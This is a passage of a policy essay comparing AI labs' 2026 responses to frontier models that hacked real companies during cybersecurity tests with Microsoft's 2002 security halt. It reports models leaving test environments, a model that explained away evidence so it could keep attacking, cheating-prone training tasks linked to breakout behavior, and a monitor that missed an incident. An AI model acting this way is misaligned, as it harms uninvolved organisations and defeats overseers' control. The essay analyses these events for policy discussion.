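| Google | Three companies | September 18 | Not misaligned |

The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google had largely the same cause. An outside testing firm, Irregular, had accidentally left internet access open. In some tests, the fictional target also had the same name as a real company. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as calling Meta's case the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed. These incidents are weaker evidence of a pattern across the industry than unrelated incidents would be. OpenAI's case was different because its models found their own way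 out of the test environment.

An open connection doesn't explain why the models used it to attack strangers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) argued that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, arguably reasonably, because they had been told they were offline. The company withdrew that interpretation in September, after researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its attack with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

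Google took a milder view of its own case. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that the incidents had caused no damage and that Gemini had stopped after determining that the systems belonged to real companies. Google may be right, since the models did not all behave alike, but it offered only a statement, and Anthropic's first explanation also sounded reasonable until Anthropic ran experiments.

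The link between product and harm is clearer in the 2026 case than it was in 2001, when Microsoft could point out that Code Red's victims had failed to install a patch. The 2026 victims were not customers. But the damage was far smaller than what the worms caused, and most people never noticed it.

### Customers and governments that can punish

Technology analyst Patrick Moorhead said in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that companies were giving security more weight when they chose AI suppliers. Gartner put similar pressure on Microsoft in 2001, but it could recommend Apache as an alternative. Customers can't punish one AI supplier by switching to another when all the leading suppliers have similar failures. A customer who left OpenAI in August 2026 over the intrusions would have found that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed some too.

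Governments have more formal power over AI developers than they had over Microsoft in 2002, but have barely used it. In Congress, supporters of the "AI Kill Switch Act", introduced in July, want to require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). On August 7 Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester sent Meta 18 groups of questions, including whether it had told any federal agency about its incident. In the same letter, she called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She wrote that Meta's model had left an isolated environment, but Irregular said it had not escaped.

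The states have acted sooner. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Even for the smallest company covered, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, which is unlikely to change a decision about a major model. An Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028, and these may matter more than the fines.

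The European Union can do much more. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarized on December 4. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, so it doesn't cover these tests. If they are right, Europe's rules don't apply to the stage of development at which all of these intrusions happened.

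### What the companies stopped

OpenAI halted work in August partly because of the intrusion and partly because Astra, its next major model, did so well in early tests that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's rules require safeguards during the development of models at that level, so the halt was partly a matter of keeping an earlier promise. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed a model over cyber concerns.

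OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, immediately after the intrusion, the company suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and later reported restarting it on August 28. OpenAI did not say when that run stopped, but if it stopped because of the intrusion, the halt lasted less than six weeks.

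Before restarting, the company separated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems. It also extended monitoring to all training and testing of its stronger models with tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Microsoft's reviewers didn't get comparable power until two years after the Windows halt.

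Monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, that leaves 100/120, or about 83 percent, of the computing power for the work itself. Unlike Microsoft's one-time halt, monitoring will be an ongoing expense for OpenAI.

Anthropic had done something closer to a security push that spring. In early April, before any of the intrusions came to light, it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Product teams paused most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work.

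| | Windows, 2002 | Anthropic, spring 2026 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Other work on Windows | Most new product features; changes to training tasks | Some research runs and the main reinforcement learning runs |
| How long | About two months | Until early summer for most teams; about a month for training tasks | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
| Staff moved | 8,500 people | About 150 product engineers, and some researchers | Number not published |
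| Main trigger | Worms, and doubts about .NET | A model that attackers would want to steal, and growing use of agents | An intrusion, and a model that might be "Critical" |

Both 2026 efforts left gaps, just as the Windows push had missed the flaw that Blaster later exploited. Anthropic admitted that its push had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed frontier training, this time without any internet access (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

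Leaders can evidently stop work for weeks. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a report by 杨 on a Chinese financial news site, says Sam Altman stated that getting AI safety right mattered more than any company's momentum. It adds that the halt in frontier model training might affect OpenAI's planned stock market listing. No AI company has yet stopped long enough to learn what it would do if its customers began to leave.

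### Remedies for the surroundings, and for the model

The companies know how to fix much of what went wrong around the models. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. These remedies resemble the Windows XP firewall.

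They help less with the models themselves. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks are a large part of the problem, especially those a model can pass only by cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while the company's released models did not misbehave as much. This is good evidence that training on such tasks can cause the behavior, and removing them is a practical remedy. During its month-long freeze in the spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of its training tasks for problems and repaired them before using them again.

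But Anthropic found no single reason why Mythos 5 had explained away the evidence. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. A programmer would not consider a buffer overflow fixed if it could still be exploited in three tries out of ten. One of Anthropic's new monitors also missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

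OpenAI reported similar progress when it released Astra, which it called better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was comparing Astra with its own earlier model on its own tests, much as Microsoft did with its early bulletin counts.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can't examine a developer's internal tests the way eEye examined Windows XP, and even the victims of an intrusion may not notice it. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems, but the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed theirs.

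The public therefore depends on what companies look for and choose to disclose, and a company that reports nothing may not have looked. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the developers in late July. Google confirmed its three cases only on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google had judged that the cases did not require public disclosure. Even a diligent search can miss cases. Anthropic overlooked its fourth incident when it first reviewed 141,006 test runs. It then widened the search to some 481 million records and found no others as serious.

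Outsiders learned far more about these failures than about what the Windows push had found. OpenAI published a technical report, and on the same day METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behavior. Anthropic released the transcript of its worst case and gave METR wide access for a separate inquiry. Since then, both companies have also let evaluators work inside them, on the terms described earlier.

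Employees are another source of information, but a less secure one since October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. They dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was the job. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but even a justified dismissal can make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

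Others left by choice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, called its culture "broken". In October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. Microsoft's history suggests this could backfire. Microsoft could halt Windows development so quickly because its own security specialists had prepared for it. A company whose specialists have all resigned would find that harder, though a public resignation may add to the pressure on it to try.

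### Whether companies can slow down on their own

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Microsoft's engineers had no need to make such a request in 2002, because their own chairman could order a slowdown. The letter implies that its signers don't expect any one company to slow down enough by itself.

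People who think the turn has already begun can point to the halts in August and the push at Anthropic. Those halts cost money and delayed research, and OpenAI changed its rules as well as repairing the immediate fault. The sceptical answer is that competition sets a limit. Suppose a halt would lower the chance of an accident by Δ*p*, the accident would do harm *H*, and the company would bear a share *s* of that harm. A company that thinks only of its own costs will halt alone if

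s × Δp × H > c

where *c* is what the halt costs it, including customers lost to rivals. With invented figures, take an accident that would do $100 billion of harm and a halt that makes it one percentage point less likely. The halt is then worth $1 billion to the world. If the company bears a tenth of the harm, the halt is worth only $100 million to it, and it won't halt at a cost of $300 million.

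Two changes would alter that decision. If all the rivals stop at once, none of them loses customers to the others, and the cost might fall below $100 million. If a law makes the company pay for half the damage, the halt is worth $500 million to it, and it will stop even if nobody else does. Executives also have motives that the inequality leaves out, including their own fear of an accident, and OpenAI did halt alone. So voluntary halts can happen, but they will probably be too short or too rare.

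In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. In September, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed an earlier call for a slowdown.

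David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. Parts of it could have that effect. Outside testing and resident evaluators cost large and small developers about the same, so they burden newcomers more. The waiting period would do the opposite by holding back whoever is ahead and giving others time to catch up. A revenue threshold like New York's would exempt small companies. A rule can benefit the companies that ask for it and still prevent accidents, so his charge is a reason to check each part of the plan rather than reject all of it.

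The history of software security partly supports the view that only law will bring lasting change. Microsoft made security a priority in 2002 without a law requiring it, but a government board found that by 2023 the company had drifted from that commitment. The companies that signed CISA's voluntary pledge could choose how to measure their progress. However, nobody has shown that binding rules work better, because Europe's are too new to judge.

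### Several rivals, and harm that no patch can undo

Microsoft lost time and money when it halted Windows development, but it lost hardly any customers because PC users had no real alternative. An AI developer that stops for two months gives its rivals that time to overtake it. Competition also has an advantage, because rivals can expose each other's failures. Anthropic began its search for intrusions because OpenAI had disclosed one, and then urged other companies to do the same.

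The more important difference is how much harm a mistake can do. Microsoft learned from repeated failures. Code Red and Nimda came before the memo, Slammer and Blaster came after it, and the company turned on the Windows firewall by default only after all four. Each time, customers could restart, patch or reinstall their machines. The intrusions of 2026 were still recoverable, since the victims could replace stolen passwords and rebuild their servers.

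Some of the accidents that AI developers now test for would be irreversible. Nobody could take back a pathogen that a model had helped to make, or a capable model that had copied itself to machines outside its developer's control. Even the people closest to the work disagree about how likely such accidents are. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, while judging current models to be low-risk.

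Liability can't deter the largest accidents, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a tenth of it. For harm on that scale, the checks have to come before the accident. Microsoft's turn to security is no precedent for this, because it came after worms had already spread through its software.
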